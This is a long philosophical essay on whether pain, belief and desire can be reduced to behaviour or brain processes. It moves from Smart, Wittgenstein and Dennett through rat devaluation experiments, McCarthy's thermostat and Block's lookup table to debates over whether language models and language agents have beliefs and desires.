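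Smart's view of sensations is clearly a reduction, since he holds that they exist and are nothing over and above brain processes. However, he does not define them by behaviour. He is attracted to the idea that saying "I am in pain" is only a sophisticated wince, but decides that people who say it are usually reporting something.

Smart's neutral wording works only if we can report that two things are alike without being able to say how. He isn't sure that we can, and says he is less confident of his answer to this objection than of any other. But people do seem to do this, for example when they see that a baby looks like its uncle before they can say whether the likeness is in the nose or the chin. A report of an orange after-image must also be about the right likeness, because what goes on in me when I see an orange is also like what goes on when I see a lemon, or even when I hear a bell,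 since I am awake each time. The obvious way to specify the right likeness is to say that the after-image and the orange *look* alike, which brings back the quality that Smart was trying to avoid.

He could say that nobody needs to specify it. Perhaps the brain goes into a similar state in both cases, and people learn to say "orange" whenever it does. That would explain well why people give the report, but Nagel would say it doesn't explain what they are reporting.

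Smart accepts the reduction mainly because it is simpler, a reason that doesn't depend on any comparison with lightning or lemons. He thinks we could not find out by experiment whether sensations are brain processes or something extra that accompanies them. Similarly, nobody can refute the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse, who held that God made the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks, but his theory leaves millions of facts about fossils unexplained. Smart thinks that adding sensations to the physical world would likewise require many special laws connecting them with the brain, none of which anyone could explain. This is a respectable reason to expect that a reduction exists. Chemists have much better evidence for their reduction, because they can show how the ions account for what acids do.

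### Rejecting the picture, or accepting private events

Wittgenstein answers the charge of denial differently. He imagines that everyone has a box with something inside that they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look in anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, and people could still use the word with one another. If so, "beetle" isn't the name of the thing in the box. Wittgenstein thinks that "pain", similarly, doesn't get its meaning by naming a private object.

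Wittgenstein denies that this makes pain a mere nothing. When an imaginary critic asks him to admit that groaning with pain is different from groaning without it, he replies, "What greater difference could there be?" He also says that denying the mental process of remembering would mean denying that anyone ever remembers anything. He rejects a picture of remembering or pain as a process like those we see around us, but hidden. He thinks philosophers go wrong before they start arguing, when they talk about mental processes, leave their nature undecided and assume that we may find out more about them some day.

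Chemists did that successfully with acids. Wittgenstein's reply may show that he doesn't deny pain exists, but he can't also use the lemon comparison, because he thinks the word "pain" doesn't work the way "acid" does. His position is neither a reduction nor an elimination, since he doesn't say that pain is really something else or that there isn't any.

In *Nicht einmal ein Etwas*, Mühlhölzer asks why we shouldn't call a pain "a something", given that when we feel it, it is simply there. He grants that someone who asks whether this pain is the same as an earlier one has no objective way to check. That is a good reason to doubt that a person could build a whole private language out of sensations. It seems less relevant to a dental patient who has only one pain and isn't comparing it with anything.

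Skinner's view of toothache is closer to common sense. Skinner (1984) writes in *Behaviorism at fifty* that a small part of the universe inside our own skin stimulates each of us. Only the patient can feel his tooth, but Skinner sees no reason to think that this gives the event a special nature or the patient a special way of knowing about it. Moore explains how people could learn words for such events from teachers who can't feel them. A child may learn to call a pain "sharp" after a sharp object has caused one, because the adults teaching the child can see the object. Early psychologists who relied on introspection claimed that a trained observer could detect as many as 42,415 sensations, and Moore doubts that anyone could have taught people to tell so many apart.

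Skinner thus reduces pain to a physical event in the body, but he eliminates inner copies of the world. He says that when someone dreams of wolves, neither wolves nor representations of wolves are present. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his complaint about inner processes was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to predicting and controlling behaviour.

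Skinner's answer to Blanshard is better than any behavioural definition of pain because it doesn't define pain as behaviour. He treats the toothache as what the patient responds to, and the patient's tendency to ask for cocaine as the response, so he can even allow that Putnam's silent sufferers are in pain. But he asserts without argument that the private event has no special nature, and Nagel would ask him how a bodily event could feel like something.

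### Dennett and Frankish on experience

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish accept that people have experiences but think we are wrong about what experiences are like. We credit a pain or a taste with a private feel that its owner knows directly, that words can't convey and that is separate from anything it makes the owner do. Dennett argued in a 1988 essay that experiences have no such special properties. He describes two coffee tasters who no longer enjoy the coffee they once loved. One says that it tastes the same but his standards have changed, and the other says that his standards are the same but the coffee now tastes different to him. If each man knew the feel of the taste directly, and it were separate from his reactions to it, he should be able to tell which change had happened. Dennett doubts that either can tell just by attending to the taste.

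Frankish calls this kind of view illusionism. If it is correct, step 3 of the relocation objection relies on the false assumption that there is still a feel left to explain once we have explained everything a sensation does. We would only have to explain why we are so sure that there is one.

Searle argues in *Our shared condition* that consciousness can't be an illusion. It can seem that there is an arch in the sky when there is only a rainbow, but if it consciously seems to you that you are conscious, then you are. He is right, and Frankish and Dennett can agree, because they don't say that nobody is conscious. Their claim is about what consciousness is like, and you can be certain that you have an experience without being an authority on its nature. Johnston uses the name Revelation for the belief that seeing yellow fully reveals the nature of yellow. Frankish and Dennett are asking us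 to give up something like this belief about experiences as well as colours.

Illusionists reduce experiences to processes in the brain but eliminate their supposed special properties, such as being beyond description or separate from all their effects. Whether this leaves room for pain depends on what is core to pain. Hurting surely is, since it would be unclear what someone meant by a toothache that had never hurt at all. But people might stop believing that hurting has these special properties without concluding that they had never been in pain. Critics reply that without these properties, what remains isn't hurting.

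In a 1993 review of Searle for The New York Review of Books, Nagel reports the even broader charge that *all* materialists deny the reality of the mind, and that most of them disguise this, even from themselves, by identifying the mind with something else. That seems unfair to Smart. Chemists identified water with H₂O without denying that water exists, so identifying one thing with another doesn't in itself deny its existence. The charge has more force against Dennett, although Nagel reads him as only setting out when we are entitled to attribute mental states, without identifying them with anything.

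Frankish has to explain why people *believe* that their experiences have a special feel. If believing anything required such a feel, his explanation would be circular. So he needs an account of belief that doesn't depend on feeling, and so does anyone who accepts the lemon comparison for belief but not for pain.

### Whether beliefs and desires need feeling

Most beliefs are unfelt most of the time. Someone may have known for years that there is a leaning tower in Pisa and hardly ever think of it. When they do think of it, they may picture the tower, but they already had the belief. In this respect beliefs are like heat in Kripke's contrast, and Stalnaker's and Lewis's definitions of belief don't mention any feeling.

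Searle nevertheless thinks that belief depends on consciousness, because he holds that a state is mental only if it is conscious or is the kind of state that could be. While you aren't thinking about the tower, all that exists is a state of your brain. In his view, nothing in that state or in the behaviour it causes makes it *about* Pisa, and it counts as a belief only because it can produce the conscious thought that the tower leans. *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, gives the example of a sunflower that turns towards the sun. In Searle's view, the sunflower has no genuine mental state about the sun, and we only talk as if it did.

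Part of Searle's reason is that we always think of things in a particular way. A man who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, though they are the same stuff. Searle thinks that facts about the man's brain and behaviour can't capture this difference, but behaviour can capture a good deal of it. If the man is offered a bottle labelled "H₂O", he may well leave it alone. Rex can't read labels, and it isn't obvious that there is any fact about which way he thinks of water.

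Searle also has to say that a child learning to talk isn't unconsciously following rules of grammar, because those rules could never become conscious thoughts. In his view, there is only a brain mechanism and a linguist describing it. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such rules count as mental. They can study the rules either way. But it matters to someone asking what the word "belief" applies to, because if Searle is right, dispositions to act are not enough for belief. A complete definition would then have to require consciousness, which brings the relocation objection back.

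Schwitzgebel's view is less demanding, because only some of the dispositions he lists are dispositions to feel. Ann's belief that it will rain would include a disposition to feel surprised if the sky stayed clear. That makes his definition more than behavioural. The relocation objection doesn't apply to it, though, because he doesn't try to define the surprise by what she does. The objection would apply only to someone who wanted to define everything on the list in terms of behaviour, and even then only to some of the items.

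A simple example suggests that feelings matter less to belief than habits of action and speech do. Suppose that after an illness Ann never felt surprise again, but still took her umbrella, bet on rain and told her friends to expect it. Most people would probably say she believed it would rain. They would be much less sure if she lost all those habits and kept only a tendency to feel surprised when the sun came out. It is harder to say whether something that has never felt anything could have beliefs. Schwitzgebel's answer that it would be a borderline case fits that uncertainty better than Searle's answer that it could not.

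Words such as "pain" may have both a functional and a conscious side. Searle once described the philosopher David Chalmers as holding that "pain" and "belief" each have two completely independent meanings, one for a process that need not be conscious and one for a conscious state. Chalmers objected to this description. Even without two separate meanings, the conscious side can matter more for some words than for others. Most people would consider a process that played every part of pain's role but never hurt a poor example of pain, but they would find a belief about Pisa that never felt like anything quite ordinary.

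Desires vary more than beliefs do in whether a feeling comes with them. Someone can want a new job for months without any particular feeling, but thirst often comes with a dry mouth. Some philosophers defined thirst as a state that dehydration typically causes and that typically makes people drink. This definition explains why Rex goes to his bowl, but it leaves out the dry mouth. We can say that Rex wants water in the same sense that someone wants a new job, and treat the dryness as a sensation that often accompanies this kind of want. The same distinction applies to Blanshard's patient, whose desire to avert the pain may be a disposition even though the pain is not.

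The comparison is strongest for words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", and for "wants" as in "wants a new job". These can all be true of someone who is asleep, just as a lemon is sour in a closed refrigerator. The comparison is weaker for "thirsty" and "angry". A man can be angry with his brother for ten years without feeling it every minute, but if he had never felt it, we would wonder whether "angry" was the right word. The comparison is weakest for "pain", and for "sour" when it means what someone feels on biting into the lemon.

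## Beliefs and desires in animals, thermostats and lookup tables

If a definition of belief mentions only behaviour, anything that behaves in the right way has beliefs, whatever goes on inside it. That seems right for a dog, and perhaps for Lewis's Martian, but wrong for a thermostat. A definition that counts too many things as having beliefs doesn't deny that people have them, so this objection doesn't support the claim that behaviourists deny the mind. But it may support the claim that they have changed the subject, as someone would by defining "witch" without mentioning magic.

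### Rats that go off their food

A chick that walks towards a bowl of food seems to want the food and to believe that walking towards it will bring the food within reach. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger made the bowl move away when a chick approached and come nearer when the chick backed off. The chicks kept approaching, so perhaps they had no such belief.

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, two British psychologists, proposed a test for such cases in 1990. On their view, we should say that an animal acts on a belief and a desire only if experiments support two claims:

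- **Belief.** The animal acts because the action leads to a certain result, and it would stop if the action no longer did so.
- **Desire.** The animal acts because it values that result now, and it would stop if it no longer valued it.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that chicks like Hershberger's still reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answer with the record of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a signal for food. When pecking was made to cancel the food, the pigeon stopped pecking, the food came back, and it started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it made the pigeon start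 pecking again.

Rats pressing levers do much better. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual test for desire, which is called a devaluation experiment:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The researchers give them pellets without the lever and inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, so that they come to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days.
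3. Both groups can press the lever again, but pressing now delivers nothing.

The rats that dislike the pellets press less than the control group. Pressing now delivers nothing, so they can't be learning from it that pressing has an unpleasant result. They have to combine two things they learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are nasty. The control group shows that the injections alone don't explain the difference. Researchers can also check that the treatment worked, as in *Stimulus control of habits*, where the treated rats later ate significantly fewer pellets.

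To test for belief, researchers break the connection between the lever and the food. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains, they start giving the animal the same food whether or not it presses. It then presses less, although it still likes the food.

Long training can change the result of the devaluation test. According to Bouton, rats that can press freely throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. They then go on pressing for pellets that they would refuse to eat. But when Bouton's team rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. These rats could earn a pellet in only about half of the tones. When the team changed the schedule so that every tone brought at least one pellet, rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention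 to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

Other laboratories have found different patterns. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training, and tested the 16-day group again after 15 more days. The rats were sensitive to devaluation only in the middle stage of training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressing for alcohol were still sensitive as a group after at least 100 sessions, though some individuals had become less sensitive and others more sensitive. In people, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which three days of extra training made no difference.

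A rat that presses out of habit may still believe that pressing brings pellets. Bouton found that moving rats to a different place, or giving them unexpected rewards, can make a habitual action sensitive to devaluation again, and he concludes that habit suppresses the earlier learning without erasing it. So the devaluation test shows what an action depends on, but the animal may have other beliefs that the action doesn't depend on. Similarly, Inspector Clouseau has two beliefs that could show the butler is lying, and he may have used only one of them.

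*Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* calls the distinction between goal-directed actions and habits "operational". If the test defined belief and desire operationally in Bridgman's strict sense, it couldn't give a wrong answer, but Heyes and Dickinson say that it can. For example, researchers might train hungry rats to work for sugar water, make them thirsty instead, see no change in how hard they work, and wrongly conclude that the rats aren't acting on a desire. Dickinson and a colleague found that the change from hunger to thirst does affect what rats do if they have already tried the sugar water and the food pellets while thirsty. *The evaluation of devaluation* similarly argues that some apparent habits in experiments on people appeared only because the researchers hadn't made the reward unattractive enough.

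Heyes and Dickinson therefore treat the test as evidence about what produces the behaviour, much as doctors treated symptoms as evidence of polio. They also say that the rationality of the animal's own psychological processes is what matters, since evolution can make behaviour look rational when those processes are not. A behaviourist like Ryle would not accept all of this.

The processes might still be very simple. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that learned associations between actions and outcomes can capture the psychology of belief and desire. A short computer program could do something similar. Suppose it presses a lever at a rate given by

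(chance of food after a press − chance of food without one) × value of the food.

If the chance of food is 0.5 with a press and 0.1 without one, and the food has a value of 10, the result is 4. The program stops pressing if it learns that food is just as likely without a press, because the difference between the chances falls to 0. It also stops if the food's value falls to 0. It therefore passes both parts of the test, though it tracks only three numbers. Anyone who is sure that the program has no beliefs can't regard passing the test as enough for belief.

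### What exactly does the dog believe?

Donald Davidson doubted that animals have beliefs. In one of his examples, a dog chases a cat and barks at an oak tree, but the cat has gone up a maple. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed last time. We could ask a person who made this mistake whether they thought the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, but nothing about the dog seems to settle whether it thinks so.

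The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists this problem, which it calls the intensionality test, as the first of Davidson's three arguments. The second, the argument from holism, is that nobody can have just one belief. Someone who believes that a cat is in an oak must also believe many other things about cats and trees, such as that trees grow, and it is hard to credit a dog with many of these beliefs. Davidson's third and main argument is that to believe something, a creature must understand that beliefs can be false. He thought that only creatures able to interpret what others say could understand this.

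The main argument is the least convincing. A rat that stops pressing when the lever stops working has corrected a mistake, and it isn't clear why it must also be able to think about mistakes. The other two arguments do show that our sentences describe animals' mental states poorly. In a 1979 article, Stich made the same point about a dog that sees its owner put a meaty bone in its dish. The dog's state works like a belief, because it comes from seeing the bone and combines with hunger to make the dog run to the dish. But the dog has no idea that bones are parts of skeletons, so if we say it believes there is a bone in the dish, we credit it with knowledge it lacks, and a better word is hard to find. Stich thought there was therefore no clear answer to whether animals have beliefs.

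Experiments can reduce the difficulty. In one version of the devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. The researchers then let it have its fill of one. If the rat then works less for that reward but keeps working for the other, it must distinguish the two rewards and know which action produces which. This doesn't show whether the rat thinks of pellets as food or only as the crunchy things that come from the lever. But if no experiment could distinguish between those two descriptions, there may be no difference in the rat either. We could then say that both English phrases describe its belief too precisely.

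### McCarthy's thermostat

Davidson's demand for a rich set of related beliefs would exclude a thermostat, but the computer scientist John McCarthy did not require one. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting and off when it is a degree warmer. He says it can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. Its goal is that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on.

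Searle made fun of this. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the same list of three. He calls the claim his favourite in the literature of exaggeration about computers. McCarthy admits to making it partly as a provocation, but he has an argument, which depends on separating two conditions:

- It is *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person.
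- It is *useful* to do so if it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict what it does, or repair or improve it.

McCarthy thinks that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, because we can understand the device without them. Ascribing beliefs becomes more useful with complicated systems. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve that kept the system from shutting off the hot water. Both guesses were wrong, but thinking in terms of beliefs had given him two sensible things to check.

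He also sets conditions on the beliefs as a whole. They should be fairly consistent, include their obvious consequences, change sensibly as information comes in, and make the machine's behaviour a reasonable way of pursuing its goals. If two accounts explain a machine equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs, so we should ascribe none to stones.

The thermostat may fail McCarthy's first condition. If you hear that Ann believes the room is too cold, you can expect her to put on a jumper, close the window or complain. If you hear that the thermostat believes it, you can expect only that it will send a signal to the boiler, so the two statements don't seem to give the same information. McCarthy could reply that they share a small part of their information, but then they may also share only a small part of their meaning.

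The thermostat also fails Heyes and Dickinson's test. Suppose an electrician mistakenly wires it to an air conditioner. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and keeps it on as the room gets colder. As with the chick whose bowl moves away, its behaviour doesn't depend on what its actions lead to. So the test excludes the thermostat, the most notorious example, although it lets in a program that keeps track of three numbers.

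A behaviourist can't attribute McCarthy's conclusion to looking only at behaviour, because McCarthy prefers structural definitions, which concern a machine's internal states, to behavioural ones. A thermostat has an internal state that a cold room causes and that turns on the heating, so it may meet even a requirement that something inside it play the part of a belief.

### Dennett on predictable believers

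In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defines a believer by how we can predict it. He describes three ways to make predictions. We can use the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the stove. We can rely on a thing's design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or we can take the intentional stance, his term for treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act to get what it wants.

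Dennett counts anything as a believer in the fullest sense if the third method reliably predicts much of its behaviour. The method works on people, fish and chess computers. It even works a little on clams and lightning. We can predict some of what they do by saying that a clam stays shut until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed, and that lightning "wants" to find the best way to the ground.

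The intentional stance can be applied even to a lectern, but we learn nothing new by doing so. Dennett supposes that the lectern he is speaking from believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay where it is, and it does. But we already knew that it wouldn't move, and chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to make a prediction.

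This answer seems to make belief depend on who is doing the predicting. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement on Wall Street from the motions of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. This raises the question of whether people would count as believers from the Martians' point of view.

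Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern in the world. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move. But the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. The Martians would miss the pattern if they didn't see what all these movements have in common.

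He then imagines one of the Martians competing with a human. They both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with somebody who is bringing the boss home within the hour. She asks this person to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who knows how much the human has left out.

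This is a good reply to the charge that belief is in the eye of the beholder, because we can't choose whether we find a pattern, even if we can choose whether to look for one. It doesn't show that the pattern *is* belief, though. Putnam could agree that people's behaviour has this pattern and say that beliefs are whatever causes it, and Dennett himself accepts that something in the brain must explain how we produce it. He also allows that there may be no single set of beliefs that best fits people who deceive or contradict themselves, in which case there is no fact about exactly what they believe. That is easier to accept for someone who is confused than for Cal, who makes the same choices as Ann although he expects rain and she doesn't.

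Dennett thinks a thermostat differs from us only in degree, though the degree is very great. We might allow it half a dozen beliefs, but they would hardly be about heat, because the same device could control the water in a tank if we connected it to a float and a tap, or the speed of a train with other connections. If we gave it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear their complaints, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would get harder and harder to find another job it could do without changes inside it. Its states would come to be about rooms and heat in particular. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" when it starts to represent the world.

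### Block's table of answers

Thermostats are easy to dismiss because they do so little, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* Ned Block describes a machine that can hold any conversation. He first looks for the best behavioural definition of intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. He settles on the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

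Most of the usual objections to behaviourism don't apply to this definition. Someone who is paralysed, or who pretends to be stupid, still has the capacity. The perfect pretender was a serious problem for definitions of pain but doesn't seem to be one here, since anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would surely be intelligent.

Block's machine is meant to be such a pretender without any intelligence. A huge team of programmers considers everything someone could type to it in an hour. For each possible opening, they write one sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give. For each thing someone could say next, they write another reply, and so on to the end of the hour. The machine only has to look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply.

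The table would be enormous even for a short conversation with few choices. Suppose the person has 20 turns and only 100 things to say at each. The table would need 100 replies for the first turn, 100 × 100 for the second and 100^20, or 10^40, for the last. Adding the earlier turns raises the total by only about 1 per cent. If each reply took up a single carbon atom, the table would weigh about 200 billion tonnes.

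Real conversations are much less restricted. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Even if the machine stores only one reply to each remark, and the person contributes 50 of the sentences, it still needs about 10^750 replies.

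Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. Block rules out only machines that work in certain ways, such as by looking up every answer. He thinks it would be crude prejudice to call Martians unintelligent because they process information differently from us.

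One reply to Block is that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent", which we normally judge by what people say and do. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. When we find this out, we stop thinking that Jones is a genius, but we haven't changed what we mean by the word. We already accept that a performance can mislead us about someone's intelligence.

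A behaviourist might answer that Jones would lose if he had to play one grandmaster alone, so his abilities do differ from a grandmaster's. That is right about Jones, but the table contains an answer for every conversation of the permitted length. A longer conversation would reveal a difference, since the machine has nothing stored for the second hour. Block replies that programmers could make a table for any given length, and that people can't go on for ever either. Few could keep up a conversation for ninety years. We could say that people *would* go on if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, but that appeals to memory and motivation, which are inner workings.

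The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block says that this doesn't matter if the behavioural definition is an analysis of what "intelligent" means, because an analysis has to be right about imaginary cases too. It matters more if the definition is a discovery, because a machine that couldn't exist wouldn't refute a finding that everything in our universe that could hold any conversation also had thoughts. Block replies that nobody has given any reason to expect such a definition to be useful in psychology. Even if somebody did, it would be odd to say that having thoughts *is* having the capacity to hold any conversation, since we would have learned only that the two occur together in practice.

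One can also accept the result, as Coelho does, and say that the machine has the mental states it displays. This is consistent, and such a table is so unlike anything we have met that our first reaction to it may not be reliable. But if the table stores the sentence "I think it's going to rain," Coelho has to say that the machine thinks so, even though nothing in it keeps track of the weather and the programmers may have died years ago.

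### Three ways to narrow the definition

Someone who thinks behavioural definitions apply to too many things could require more varied behaviour, add a condition about inner workings, or say that things can be believers to a greater or lesser degree.

The first remedy keeps the definition behavioural. Jonathan Bennett suggests a version of it in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways and in response to many different sights and smells. In all these cases the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. For a simple thermostat, one mechanism covers every case, so mentioning beliefs adds nothing. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, adds that we can't interpret a single piece of behaviour by itself and have to study whole classes of situations.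 The devaluation experiments do this by comparing behaviour before and after the pellets become nasty, since a rat with a habit and a rat that wants the pellets may press equally hard until then. But however much conversation or movement we require, we can imagine a bigger lookup table that provides it.

A definition of belief can exclude Block's lookup table by adding a condition about inner workings. For example, it could require that a belief be a state the machine can combine with many others to work out new responses. The table's entries fail this condition because each applies to only one moment in one conversation. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that even a behaviourist can mention the inner states that give a creature its tendencies to behave. He thinks the real weakness of behaviourism is that it leaves no room for these states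 to represent anything. A behaviourist who allowed them to do so would hold something close to Lewis's view.

It is hard to say which inner workings are good enough. Block offers no general account, and compares himself to someone who can see that a paper clip isn't alive without being able to define life. He is also inclined to say that a computer isn't intelligent if it acts exactly as you would by calculating the path of every particle in your body. That is much more doubtful than his verdict on the lookup table, because the calculation would include a counterpart of everything that happens in your brain.

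The third remedy, Dennett's, avoids having to find a point between the thermostat and Rex where belief begins. The history of sourness makes this look reasonable. Even pure water contains some hydrogen ions, but nobody concludes that water is sour or that lemons aren't. Similarly, a thermostat could have a trace of what makes Ann a believer, and it could still be wrong to say that the thermostat believes anything.

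| | More varied behaviour | Inner workings | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | Not a believer | Depends on the condition | Hardly a believer at all |
| Rat that stops pressing for nasty pellets | Probably a believer | A believer if it combines what it has learned | Well above the thermostat |
| Block's table | A believer | Not a believer | Depends on what the scale measures |

The last entry is a problem for anyone who thinks it is enough to say that belief comes in degrees. Lemon juice and water differ in how much they have of one thing, which chemists have identified. Dennett measures belief by how well we can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, but he also argues that only a system with some compact way of representing the world could behave as flexibly as we do. He is probably right in practice, since a table of answers grows so fast. But if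 we measure belief by conversation alone and ignore inner workings, Block's machine is a believer to the same degree as Aunt Bertha.

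## Beliefs and desires in language models

Nobody can build Block's table of answers, but people now talk every day to machines that can converse on almost any subject. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple adjustable units, that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing and then adjust it by rewarding good answers. It has no stored list of replies, so it must work out an answer to a question that nobody has asked before. Block's reason for denying that his machine thinks therefore doesn't apply to a language model. There may be other reasons to deny that a language model has beliefs, but their strength depends on what a belief is.

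### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theories of belief and desire to what they call language agents. A language agent is a program built around a language model, with files that record in plain English what it has observed, what it is after and what it plans to do. Their main example is a group of agents that researchers put in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. Each agent works like this:

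1. The program writes whatever the agent observes into a file, as English sentences.
2. The language model rates the importance of these memories and picks out the ones that matter now.
3. It draws general conclusions from them, for instance about the agent's relationships.
4. It writes a plan for the day, which guides what the agent does and which it can revise if something happens.

One agent's file gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers to plan the party.

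On Stalnaker's definition, this agent wants the party, because it tends to act in ways that would bring the party about if its recorded observations were true. It also wants the party on Dennett's view, since it is hard to see what all those conversations had in common without mentioning the party. Other theories require something inside the agent that represents the party. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires must have content that the world can match or fail to match, must cause things, and must largely obey the generalisations of common-sense psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think an English sentence in the agent's file meets all three conditions. The files also easily satisfy Lewis's role definition, because the programmers designed them to do what everyone knows beliefs and desires do.

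A few theories are harder to satisfy. If the agents feel nothing, they are only borderline believers on Schwitzgebel's theory, and they have no desires if desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it. Some philosophers take the causal roles of belief and desire from scientific research on human thinking, not from platitudes, and the agents' internal workings may be too different from ours to fit those roles.

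The argument about the files is slightly incomplete. The sentence "You want to hold a party" is a candidate for a desire because the agent's plans depend on it, not merely because it is in a file. Anyone could check this dependence by changing the sentence and running the town again, much as researchers make pellets nasty and watch what the rat does. The argument also establishes only what the theories imply, so someone who is certain that these agents have no beliefs can reject the theories, as Block rejected behavioural definitions of intelligence.

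Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less confident about a language model without the files, because they aren't sure its desires are stable enough. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that such models meet the key conditions several theories set for inner representations. They find the evidence that the models have steady dispositions to act suggestive but not decisive.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

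In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue, a speaker tries to give a talk about language models' beliefs. When the audience objects to the word "beliefs", the speaker offers "probability distribution", but someone says that the numbers may not be real probabilities. The speaker then suggests "belief-like representation", but nobody knows what it means. Finally the speaker tries "risk representations", and someone protests that models don't feel things.

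Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that there are several notions close to "belief", which we could call belief1, belief2 and so on. He thinks that arguing over which of them is really belief is at least partly arguing over a word. But which systems have each of these states is not a verbal question. A thermostat could have belief in a sense that requires only a state representing the temperature, and lack it in a sense that requires consciousness. Two people could then agree on every fact about the thermostat and still disagree about whether it has beliefs, because they use the word differently.

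In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the models we talk to as having what he calls "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes that it will rain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it will rain. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that philosophers like Dennett offer this as a theory of belief, while Chalmers offers it only as a stipulation. His definition therefore leaves open whether the system believes anything in the ordinary sense. It is still useful to an engineer who needs to know which folder a model "thinks" a file is in, because the engineer can use it without first discussing consciousness.

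Even quasi-belief has a condition. If a model's behaviour changes with every small change in the question, no interpretation will fit it.

### Continuing text and playing characters

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that the better language models become at imitating human language, the more we will be tempted to see them as human. Words like "knows" and "believes" add to the temptation, so he advised people to keep reminding themselves how the models work. On this view, a model that answers "Paris" when you ask for the capital of France is supplying the word likely to come next, not telling you what it believes.

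Chalmers replies that developers also reward models for true answers, and that predicting text very well may require mostly true beliefs about the world. The second reply is better, because "predicts the next word" describes a model's task without specifying how the model performs it. A model might predict the next word by keeping track of what the text is about.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a model's words could have meanings only if the right kinds of intentions lay behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. It allows that people can still learn truths from models' output. Even if the argument is right about meaning, it doesn't help to decide whether models have beliefs and desires, because intentions are among the mental states in dispute.

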